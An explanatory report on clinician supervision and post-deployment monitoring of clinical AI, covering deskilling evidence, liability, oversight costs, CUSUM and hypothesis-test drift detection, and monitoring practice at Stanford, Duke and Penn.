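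Budzyń and colleagues (2025) then examined how well doctors who used such software performed without it. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas may leave more patients at risk of cancer.

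A Norwegian trial was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
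| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Individually, three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers examined their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using the software. However, the Polish situation is the relevant one for supervision, because a doctor who supervises AI uses it all the time.

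The Norwegian result has other limits as evidence that using AI does not erode doctors' skills. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, where the earlier randomised trial had found much of AI's benefit and where a loss of vigilance might show first. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range included a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

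Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better on some quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study used past records and included only six doctors, so the difference might reflect who happened to be in each group.

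A loss of skill would matter most when the software failed. If the invented hospital's doctors declined by about a fifth, as the Polish doctors did, they would find 55% of sepsis cases unaided instead of 70%. Each week they would miss four or five of the 10 cases that the alert misses, not counting any they missed because automation bias made them less watchful. If the alert then broke down for a week, they would miss 22 or 23 of the 50 cases, compared with 15 before the hospital introduced the alert.

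### Who is responsible for a missed error?

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that governance leaves far too much to the clinician using the system. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his reasons as clinicians' lack of time and expertise, and automation bias. Clinicians may also lack basic information about the product. The racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. For the rest, doctors had little way of knowing which patients' results to treat with more caution.

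Better training would not solve the whole problem, because often no expert is available. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer. He therefore wants regulators to approve some systems for use without a clinician. Requiring expert supervision could keep AI out of the places that most lack experts, or lead clinics there to name a supervisor without the skill.

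Price also notes that people disagree about the supervisor's purpose. The hospital may want the doctor to improve accuracy across all patients. A patient may want a doctor who puts that patient's interests first or treats them with dignity, and doctors may want to keep control because their status depends on it. A doctor told only to "review" the sepsis alert might confirm the diagnosis, check that the antibiotic is safe or explain the treatment to the family. These tasks take different amounts of time, and only some would catch a false alert.

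Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the moral side of this argument. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. This shifts final responsibility for a product's safety from its developer to clinicians, who did not design it. It also weakens the developer's incentive to test the product, if the developer can expect a court to blame the clinician for missing a fault.

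The law gives doctors little guidance on when to disagree with an AI system. Courts generally judge negligence by whether a doctor departed from the usual standard of care, and no such standard exists yet for AI. Sánchez explains that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon's thyroid case has good reason to order the biopsy, because a missed cancer is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary test. Fear of liability may therefore make doctors worse at stopping false alarms. It does not have the same effect when the software gives no warning, because a doctor can then order an extra test without overriding one.

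These cases are starting to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors' misuse of AI has also led to referrals to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with a reason beyond the fact that the software produced it, and to write that reason down. This is good advice for the doctor, but each note takes time and does not make the developer any more responsible.

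Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call much of this oversight "symbolic reassurance" in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They argue that a single reviewer sees individual patients and may not notice a harm that falls mainly on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. They also point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that constant supervision is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

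They want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to carry more of the liability that now falls on clinicians. They would also treat AI output as one opinion among several in a clinical discussion. Moving more liability to institutions seems the most useful proposal, because a hospital or developer can change the product while a ward doctor usually cannot. The last proposal is less convincing on its own, since the experiments show that a confident opinion can mislead the other participants.

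The critics have a strong case against relying on clinicians as the only safeguard, but they have not shown that supervision is worthless. Evidence from speech recognition suggests that it can be very effective when an error is easy to recognise. Most of the alarming figures also come from tests with far more errors than clinicians would normally see.

### What would proper supervision cost?

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen agree that a clinician's presence is not enough, but think hospitals can make clinicians' judgement more effective. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises their four conditions: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. Hospitals would have to plan for these from the time they buy a system until they retire it, instead of relying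 on individual clinicians to be vigilant.

The conditions are sensible, but they all require resources. The invented hospital, with 50 doctors and 1,000 admissions a week, gives a rough idea of how much they require.

The doctors mainly need to know that the alert misses one sepsis case in five and that about seven in ten alerts are false. A half-hour briefing would take 25 hours of staff time in total. A 20-hour course like the one in Pakistan would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one doctor's working year, and the hospital would have to repeat it for new staff. The briefing seems better until someone shows that the longer course reduces errors. Someone would also have to keep the figures up to date, because doctors who learned last year's miss rate may trust the alert too much.

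The time needed depends on which patients the doctors check. If a proper assessment takes five minutes, the 135 alerts need just over 11 hours a week, and 50 doctors can probably spare that. But the 10 missed cases are among the 865 patients without an alert. Assessing all of them would take 72 hours a week, or nearly two full-time doctors. If this uncovered seven of the missed cases, it would take about ten hours of work to find each one. Doctors examine these patients anyway, so not all of this time would be extra, but a hospital cannot use the alerts to shorten those examinations and still expect doctors to catch the cases the system misses.

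As a less time-consuming protection, Pesapane suggests that clinicians form their own view before they open the AI's output. At the invented hospital, a doctor could record whether they suspected sepsis before seeing the score. This would take about 17 hours a week at one minute per patient, and it would also cover patients without an alert. It might delay treatment for the sickest patients, so the hospital would have to show alerts for very high scores immediately.

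Giving doctors the authority to overrule the software takes less staff time but requires more from the hospital's management. A junior doctor who doubts an alert needs to know that the hospital will support a reasonable decision, even if the patient later turns out to have sepsis. Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note whenever the doctor and the software disagree. If doctors rejected all 95 false alerts and spent a minute on each note, the notes would take about an hour and a half a week.

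The hospital could then count how often doctors override the alert, but Sánchez warns that the count is hard to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that doctors accept everything or that the software is accurate. A high rate may mean that doctors are thinking carefully or that they are tired of false alerts. Somebody has to review the individual decisions to find out which explanation is right.

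Whether clinicians can intervene depends on how the hospital sets up the software. A doctor can ignore an on-screen alert. If the software orders antibiotics itself, the doctor needs enough time to cancel the order, but waiting also delays treatment for patients who do have sepsis. To stop a faulty alert across the whole hospital, staff need to be able to reach someone authorized to switch it off, including at night.

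Clinicians also need to be able to work without AI. Sánchez proposes that departments regularly test how well they do this, although nobody yet knows how often. On the invented figures, switching the alert off for a week would mean 15 missed cases instead of 3 to 6. It would be better for the hospital to test its doctors on past or simulated cases, even though this is a less realistic measure of what they would notice on a busy night.

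## How does monitoring detect that a system has got worse?

No single doctor at the invented hospital would notice if the sepsis alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, so someone has to pool the cases and decide whether the alert has missed more than chance would explain. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out that hospitals already have methods for tracking the quality of care, and propose that each hospital create a unit to apply them to AI.

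### One monitoring cycle

At the invented hospital, one cycle would go like this:

1. Choose the measures. Staff pick sensitivity, because a missed case is the most dangerous error.
2. Set a baseline. The silent trial found that the alert flagged 160 of 200 sepsis cases, or 80%.
3. Collect data. Reviewers confirm which patients had sepsis, including patients without an alert, and compare the list with the stored alerts.
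4. Test for change. Staff apply a rule, chosen in advance, for telling a real decline from a bad week.
5. Find the cause. It might be the software, the data, the patients or the reviewers' own labelling.
6. Act. Staff repair the data feed, adjust the model, restrict its use or switch it off, and then set a new baseline if they have changed anything.

The test in step 4 is necessary because results vary even when nothing is wrong. With 50 cases a week and a true sensitivity of 80%, the alert will miss between 5 and 15 cases in about 19 weeks out of 20. Feng and colleagues use terms from industrial quality control to distinguish common-cause variation, which is the ordinary scatter in a stable system, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. A week with 14 missed cases could reflect either kind of variation.

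### Inputs, outputs, use and outcomes

Staff can watch four things, and a change in any one of them leaves something open:

| What staff watch | What a change shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages and laboratory results | The software is working on different data | Whether its outputs are any worse |
| Outputs, such as the number of alerts | The patients, the data or the software has changed | Which one, and whether the alerts are less accurate |
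| Clinicians' use, such as how often they override alerts | Doctors are responding differently | Whether the doctors or the alerts have changed |
| Patient outcomes, such as deaths from sepsis | Patients are doing better or worse | Whether the software had anything to do with it |

Reviewers calculate sensitivity by comparing the software's outputs with confirmed diagnoses. A fall in sensitivity is the most direct evidence that the software has got worse, but it doesn't identify the cause.

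Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, divide drift into three types:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but their link with the outcome does not. A hospital might adopt a new test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, whose results are not comparable with the old ones.
- In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter, but patients who have it look the same as before.
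- In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different. A new variant of a disease might change which symptoms predict a bad outcome.

None of these changes necessarily makes the software worse. A hospital that starts admitting more elderly patients has a covariate shift, but the alert may or may not work well for them. Feng and colleagues cite a model for predicting hospital admission from the emergency department that got worse when COVID-19 arrived, because the epidemic changed inputs such as patients' breathing rates and how they reached the hospital.

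Monitoring only the inputs cannot reveal pure concept drift, because the inputs look the same. Accuracy can also mislead if it is the only thing tracked. In the invented hospital's quiet week, the share of alerts that were correct fell although the model had not changed. Sensitivity is a better measure there because it doesn't depend directly on how common sepsis is.

Some developers also track which inputs contribute most to a model's predictions. Feng and colleagues warn against over-interpreting changes in these contributions. If blood pressure starts to contribute more, its values have shifted towards those the model gives more weight, but blood pressure may have become a worse predictor of the outcome.

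### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a running score that rises when results look bad and falls when they look good. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial production. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) applied it to newborns with low Apgar scores, a rating of a baby's condition shortly after birth. They used births from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline, monitored births in 2005, and designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score.

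For the sepsis alert, the hospital has to name two values in advance: the sensitivity it expects (80%) and a sensitivity it would consider a serious failure (60%). Each confirmed sepsis case then adds to the score according to how much better one value explains it than the other. The alert misses 20% of cases if all is well and 40% if it has failed, so a miss is twice as likely under failure. A caught case is slightly less likely under failure, 60% compared with 80%. Taking logarithms lets staff add these ratios up:

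- a missed case adds ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.69
- a caught case adds ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ −0.29

The score after each case is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + w),

where w is the value for that case and S₀ is 0. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 5. Eight invented cases show how it moves:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
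| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The score never goes below zero because a long run of good results would otherwise delay detection of a later failure. While sensitivity stays at 80%, the average case changes the score by 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.29, or about −0.09. Without the floor, 1,000 cases at this sensitivity would take the score to roughly −90. If the alert then failed, it would take hundreds of cases just to get the score back to zero.

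Once sensitivity falls to 60%, the average case adds 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.1, so the score needs roughly 50 cases to climb to 5. The floor shortens this a little by discarding some negative values, and the average is slightly over 40. At 50 sepsis cases a week, the alarm therefore sounds after about a week's worth of confirmed cases. By then the alert will have missed about nine more patients than it would have missed at its old sensitivity. (The hospital also has to wait for reviewers to confirm the cases.)

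False alarms are much rarer, because the score would have to climb to 5 while its average movement was downward. A standard approximation for the number of cases between false alarms, with h for the threshold, is

(eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0915,

where 0.0915 is the average downward movement before rounding. With h = 5 this comes to about 1,550 cases, or 31 weeks. The true figure is somewhat higher because the formula ignores how far the final miss carries the score past 5.

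A simpler method would work about as well for a failure this large. If staff counted misses each week and investigated whenever there were 17 or more, they would have a false alarm about once in 70 weeks and an 84% chance of detecting the fall in its first full week. The chart is more useful when there are fewer cases. At a hospital with 10 sepsis cases a week, a rule of investigating at six or more misses would take six weeks on average to detect the fall, while the chart would take about four, with fewer false alarms.

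The chart is also slower to detect failures it was not designed for. If sensitivity fell only to 70%, the average case would add almost nothing to the score, which would take nearly three weeks to reach 5, mainly through chance variation. A hospital that wants to detect a fall to 70% should put 70% into the formula, though it will then need more cases to distinguish that from normal sensitivity.

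An error in the baseline can also cause false alarms. The silent trial had a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, so the alert's true sensitivity might have been 76% from the start. The chart would then give false alarms several times as often, although nothing had got worse. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) list the need for a stable initial period as a limitation of the method in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*. A silent trial can supply that period.

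### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would lengthen the delay by about ten cases and make false alarms nearly three times less frequent. Lowering it to 4 would have the opposite effects. At the invented hospital, the shorter delay would save about two patients from a missed diagnosis each time the alert really failed, but staff would face a false alarm about every 11 weeks instead of every 31. Protecting those two patients seems worth a few extra investigations a year, as long as staff keep investigating properly and don't start to assume that every alarm is false, in which case the lower threshold would gain nothing.

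The same pattern appears when the chart tracks a daily average instead of individual cases. In that version, staff add up how far each day's result lies from the baseline, after subtracting an allowance so that small deviations don't count. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the common settings as an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of four. Prathapan and colleagues, half of whom worked at the FDA, simulated a model whose average performance fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05 from day to day:

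| Threshold | Allowance | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |

A larger allowance made false alarms very rare, but staff would have used a worse model for six months before finding out. These results come from a sudden change in clean simulated data, and detection would probably be harder with a hospital's data.

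Monitoring can miss some changes even at a sensitive threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a way of auditing clinical risk models, reports 48 runs across 16 diseases, with a deliberate shift in the data in each run. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the chart detected 41 of the 48 shifts and gave 59 false alarms. At eight, it detected 38 and gave 11 false alarms. The higher threshold looks better here because it gave far fewer false alarms and missed only three more shifts, but even the lower threshold missed seven.

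Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that starts from the false alarm rate a user will accept, then calculates the settings and the delay to expect for a given fall in performance. This order is sensible because a hospital knows how many investigations it can carry out but probably doesn't know what allowance to choose.

### Separate tests for changed data and lost performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should rest on formal hypothesis tests, and that hospitals should test for changed data and for lost performance separately. A hypothesis test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results would be unlikely were it true. The two null hypotheses are

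- data: p₀ = p₁
- performance: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after deployment, M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance in each period, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate.

Staff can use a permutation test to check whether the data have changed, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. They measure the difference between the old and new records, then pool the records and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes. They repeat the split perhaps 1,000 times, measuring the difference between the two groups each time. If fewer than 5% of the splits produce a difference as large as the real one, they conclude that the data have changed.

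Such a change may not matter. Suppose the invented hospital compares two periods of 4,000 admissions each, and patients' ages have a standard deviation of 18 years. A difference of about ten months in average age would be statistically significant but would hardly affect a sepsis alert. This is a good reason to run the separate performance test and to choose τ on clinical grounds.

Suppose the hospital sets τ at 5 percentage points and compares 200 new sepsis cases with the 200 from the silent trial. If sensitivity has gone from 80% to 60%, the drop exceeds τ by 15 points. The standard error of the difference is

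√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

so the excess is more than three standard errors, well past the 1.64 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. A drop to 70% would exceed τ by 5 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, and the hospital could not yet conclude that performance had fallen too far. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum. It would stop a hospital from accepting a series of small declines, each measured against the last baseline.

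Labels are expensive, but there are ways to use fewer. Staff can test the inputs first and test the model's performance only if the inputs have changed. They can label the cases most likely to be informative, such as those where the model is least certain. Or they can use a stand-in outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to five days.

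These methods save work but can miss problems. A hospital that tests performance only after the model's inputs change will overlook concept drift, so Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for it, which needs labels. Concentrating on uncertain cases could also leave out patients to whom the sepsis alert confidently gave a low score, including some of the most dangerous misses. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that choose cases selectively while keeping the test valid, but a hospital could not calculate sensitivity from borderline patients alone.

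Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% when nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the overall rate of false alarms.

Some researchers class the cumulative sum chart as a heuristic rather than a formal test. Feng and colleagues are more favourable, and say that careful design can keep its false alarms below a chosen rate. A chart is better for continuous monitoring, because an ordinary test run every week at the 5% level would give a false alarm about every 20 weeks. A formal test is better for answering a single question, such as whether the alert still meets its specification after a change of laboratory equipment.

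### Monitoring without labels

A hospital can also chart a model's outputs without knowing which were right. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tracked the share of mammograms that an AI model called negative. When that share shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change in an average of five days, with 293 days between false alarms.

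The share of outputs that are positive depends on the mix of patients, so *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, adjusts for that mix. The researchers used baseline scans to estimate how likely the AI was to report each finding, given details such as the patient's age and sex. They then compared its later outputs with those estimates, using one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output and another to detect a halving. For complicated inputs such as sound recordings, staff can chart a single number that measures how much new data differ from old data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that did this with recordings used to detect COVID-19.

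The sepsis alert shows when these methods mislead. Alerts come from 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, so if a share p of patients have sepsis, the share with an alert is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.7p. Staff can turn this around to estimate the number of sepsis cases from the number of alerts. Dolin and colleagues mention a general form of the method, called Black Box Shift Estimation. It works in a quiet week but fails when the alert itself gets worse:

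| Invented week | True sepsis cases | Alerts | Sepsis cases estimated from alerts | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 135 | 50 | 10 |
| Quiet, alert unchanged | 25 | About 118 | 25 | 5 |
| Alert's sensitivity down to 60% | 50 | 125 | 36 | 20 |

Estimating how common sepsis is from the number of alerts assumes that the alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is what the hospital wants to check. In the week when the alert fails, the hospital would therefore conclude that sepsis had become rarer. No threshold on the number of alerts could pick out the failure and ignore the harmless quiet week, because the number changes more in the quiet week.

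*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods for detecting drift in the data, using both the appearance of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and artificial changes. Performance was a poor guide to whether the data had changed, and the success of drift detection depended heavily on the number of images and on patients' characteristics. The researchers argue for tracking the data as well as performance, particularly when labels are costly. That seems right if staff treat a change in the data as a reason to label some cases, but unchanged data doesn't prove that the software still works.

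### From alarm to action

When an alarm goes off, staff have to investigate to find out what to repair. Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram. Staff write the drop in performance at one end and list possible causes on branches, grouped by type. Feng and colleagues also suggest that the monitoring team subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, which may reveal the cause faster than a statistical method such as a likelihood ratio. For example, if the sepsis alert got worse on the day a new laboratory machine arrived, the machine is the obvious thing to check first.

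Charting a system's inputs and prediction errors separately can help show why its performance has got worse. Feng and colleagues did this in a simulation of an alert for dangerously low blood pressure, with a chart for each of its two inputs and another for its errors. At the 30th patient, they changed the average starting blood pressure slightly and the link between inputs and outcome more strongly. An alarm came five patients later. If only the inputs had changed, the team might look for a new group of patients or a faulty sensor. A change in the link would suggest a new treatment policy or a new disease. Real cases will often be less clear, and FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists understanding the causes of changes in performance among the aims of the agency's current research.

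The team should also check whether the change is lasting. In simulations, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used the chart to distinguish temporary drops in sensitivity from a permanent one that called for changes to the model. But a temporary drop still harms patients while it lasts, so doctors need to hear about an alarm before the team finishes investigating.

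The remedy depends on the cause. If a new machine reports results in different units, staff should correct the conversion and leave the model alone. If the model's risk estimates have become too low for everyone, staff can recalibrate it by converting its old scores to new ones. Retraining can deal with more complicated changes, but a model retrained on a small amount of recent data may fit random patterns in it. Feng and colleagues note that medical data usually accumulate slowly and that simple updates are often highly effective. Any update can make a model worse, so the hospital should test the new version silently before relying on it.

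Measured performance can also fall because doctors act on the alerts, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adapts the chart to allow for this.

### Generative systems

Most of the methods so far depend on comparing an output with a known outcome, which a drafted message or a conversation usually lacks. Dolin and colleagues explicitly exclude generative systems from their framework. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) combine standard benchmarks, review by clinicians and automated graders in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. Most of the team work for Google, which sells such systems, but they are fairly frank about the weaknesses of each method.

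A company can detect changes in the system itself by running the same benchmark every night and after every update. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but the questions may have been in the model's training data, so it could score well without being able to handle new ones. A fixed benchmark also cannot detect a change in what people ask. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect users to change their questions as they get used to a system, so the answers users receive could get worse while the benchmark score stays the same.

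Clinicians can review a sample of real answers instead. The cumulative sum chart works here too, with "harmful" and "acceptable" in place of "missed" and "caught". Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers are harmful and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2%. Each harmful answer adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69, and each acceptable one subtracts 0.01. After the rise, the chart needs more than 1,000 reviewed answers to reach the alarm threshold of 5. If clinicians review 200 a week, the harm rate could stay doubled for about six weeks before an alarm.

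Reviewers also disagree with each other, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. If the hospital changes its reviewers halfway through the year, the measured harm rate may change even if the assistant does not. It would help to have two clinicians rate some of the same answers and to include a few old answers in each new batch.

An automated grader is a language model that scores answers against written criteria. It can score all 10,000 answers from a week, so a rise in harmful ones should show up much sooner. But graders tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers from their own model. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore prefer a grader from a different family of models, and want developers to check its scores against expert ratings.

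Some of these checks have gone well. In 2025 Emma Croxford and colleagues compared language models with clinicians as judges of AI-written summaries of patient records. The best model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the clinicians' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. The result is encouraging for judging the general quality of summaries, but it doesn't show that a model can find a rare dangerous sentence.

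Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor measure of how well a grader detects rare faults. Suppose that 100 of the invented assistant's 10,000 weekly answers are harmful, and that a grader flags 90 of them along with 5% of the acceptable answers. It would agree with clinicians on about 95% of answers, while a grader that approved everything would agree with them on 99%. The hospital needs to know separately how many harmful answers the grader finds and how many acceptable ones it flags.

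With the better grader, clinicians would read 585 flagged answers instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which several AI checks clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to clinicians. Clinicians would still have to read some of the cleared answers, because the other 10 harmful ones are among them. Only about one in 940 cleared answers would be harmful, so a weekly sample of 200 would usually contain none, and the hospital would need months of samples to estimate how many the grader was missing.

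## Who monitors clinical AI in practice, and how well?

Monitoring works only if somebody confirms the diagnoses, runs the tests and answers the alarms. US device rules leave much of this work unassigned. A company that sells a device must investigate complaints and tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, but for most 510(k) products it does not have to keep measuring accuracy. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the device rules do not require them to check whether their software still works.

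The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the provider and the hospital, although these have been postponed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that they divide the work explicitly when the hospital buys the product. The vendor of the invented sepsis alert needs the hospital's records to calculate the alert's sensitivity, and the hospital may need the vendor's help to find out why the model changed.

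### Stanford's monitoring plans

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems for integrity, performance and impact. Integrity means the software is running without errors and changes to other hospital systems have not disrupted it. Performance means it stays accurate as patients and medical practice change. Impact means it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each system has a plan that specifies what staff measure, when they review it, who has to act on a change and what that person should do.

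IHI, a non-profit organisation that works on the quality of care, reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Combined with Stanford's headings, this could give the invented hospital the following plan:

| Heading | Invented measure | Review | Who acts | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of admissions that received a risk score | Daily | IT professional | Repair the data feed and warn the wards |
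| Performance | Sensitivity | Weekly | Data scientist | Investigate, recalibrate or restrict the alert |
| Impact | Time from arrival to antibiotics in patients with sepsis | Quarterly | Clinical lead | Keep, redesign or retire the alert |

The impact row lets the hospital retire an alert that is accurate but useless. If doctors already suspect sepsis in every patient the alert flags, the alert's sensitivity could stay at 80% for years without any patient getting antibiotics sooner.

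Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources. They also warn that people in a large organisation may define success differently. In an earlier Stanford project, reported in 2022 by Jonathan Lu and colleagues, auditing two models that flag patients for a conversation about end-of-life care took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. At that rate, auditing 30 models once a year would take about 1,700 hours, or nearly one full-time employee. A large hospital can afford that. The delay is more worrying, because a model could fail and harm patients long before such a slow audit was finished.

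Scientific American quotes Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asking whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The 20% figure is hypothetical, but the question is fair because hospitals often buy these tools to save money.

### Duke's record-search tool

Duke's health system has described its oversight of one generative product, Scout, in more detail. Scout searches a single patient's record and writes an answer with a citation for each claim, but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months. They work at the institute that built and runs Scout, so their assessment is not independent.

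Duke expanded access gradually. A randomised trial ran from September to December 2025, alongside a limited launch to staff who had agreed to take part in the research. From January to April 2026 the health system reviewed the software's security, and its committee for clinical algorithms then confirmed its approval. On 9 July, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, whose holders first had to take a course of about 11 minutes.

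Users can save an instruction, such as one for drafting a discharge summary, and use it again for other patients. Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved task:

| Users of the saved task | Evidence or checks required |
|---|---|
| One | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5, as a trial | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, over at least five patient cases |
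| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety added to the criteria |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated fact-checking, consistency checks and audits by a language model, with major findings reported to the governance body |

Matching the checks to the number of patients at risk is sensible, but the early thresholds are weak. With five cases, a success rate above 85% means all five must pass, and a task that fails one time in five would still pass all five about a third of the time. Even 30 runs without a fault are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, users had saved and run 752 tasks, two of which were approved for the whole health system. Most saved tasks therefore relied on individual users or small groups to catch mistakes.

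Duke found and fixed two faults in Scout in the spring of 2026. In April, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first for that task and later for all of Scout. No affected output reached a patient's chart.

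In May, testing showed that Scout's evidence retrieval could fail midway through a task, so Scout could, in principle, have answered without any evidence. Duke moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that Scout must pass before each release. It also replaced informal complaints with an error-reporting form inside the software.

Staff found both faults by testing the software, and they found the dosing error before the task went into clinical use. The episode is therefore better evidence for testing in stages than for statistical monitoring. But some staff had been using Scout for about seven months when testing revealed the second fault. Duke's logs let staff identify users whom a fault might have affected.

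Running the model cost an estimated $124,151 over 46 weeks, or about $1.68 a task. That figure covers computing but not the clinicians and engineers who check the results.

Duke's wider committee system also covers other algorithms. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes it as four phases with checkpoints, one of which is a silent evaluation. *AEGIS*, which presents a competing automated system, describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift. Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes a shared dashboard, with a page for each model, that is meant to make monitoring easier for staff. It lists supporting teams spread across the health system as one difficulty.

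### Cases in which monitoring found a problem

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment preferences. A routine check showed that it had become 7 percentage points worse at identifying these patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, thinks it failed to prompt hundreds of conversations. He told KFF Health News that several other algorithms probably got worse in the same period, and that "many institutions are not routinely monitoring the performance" of their algorithms.

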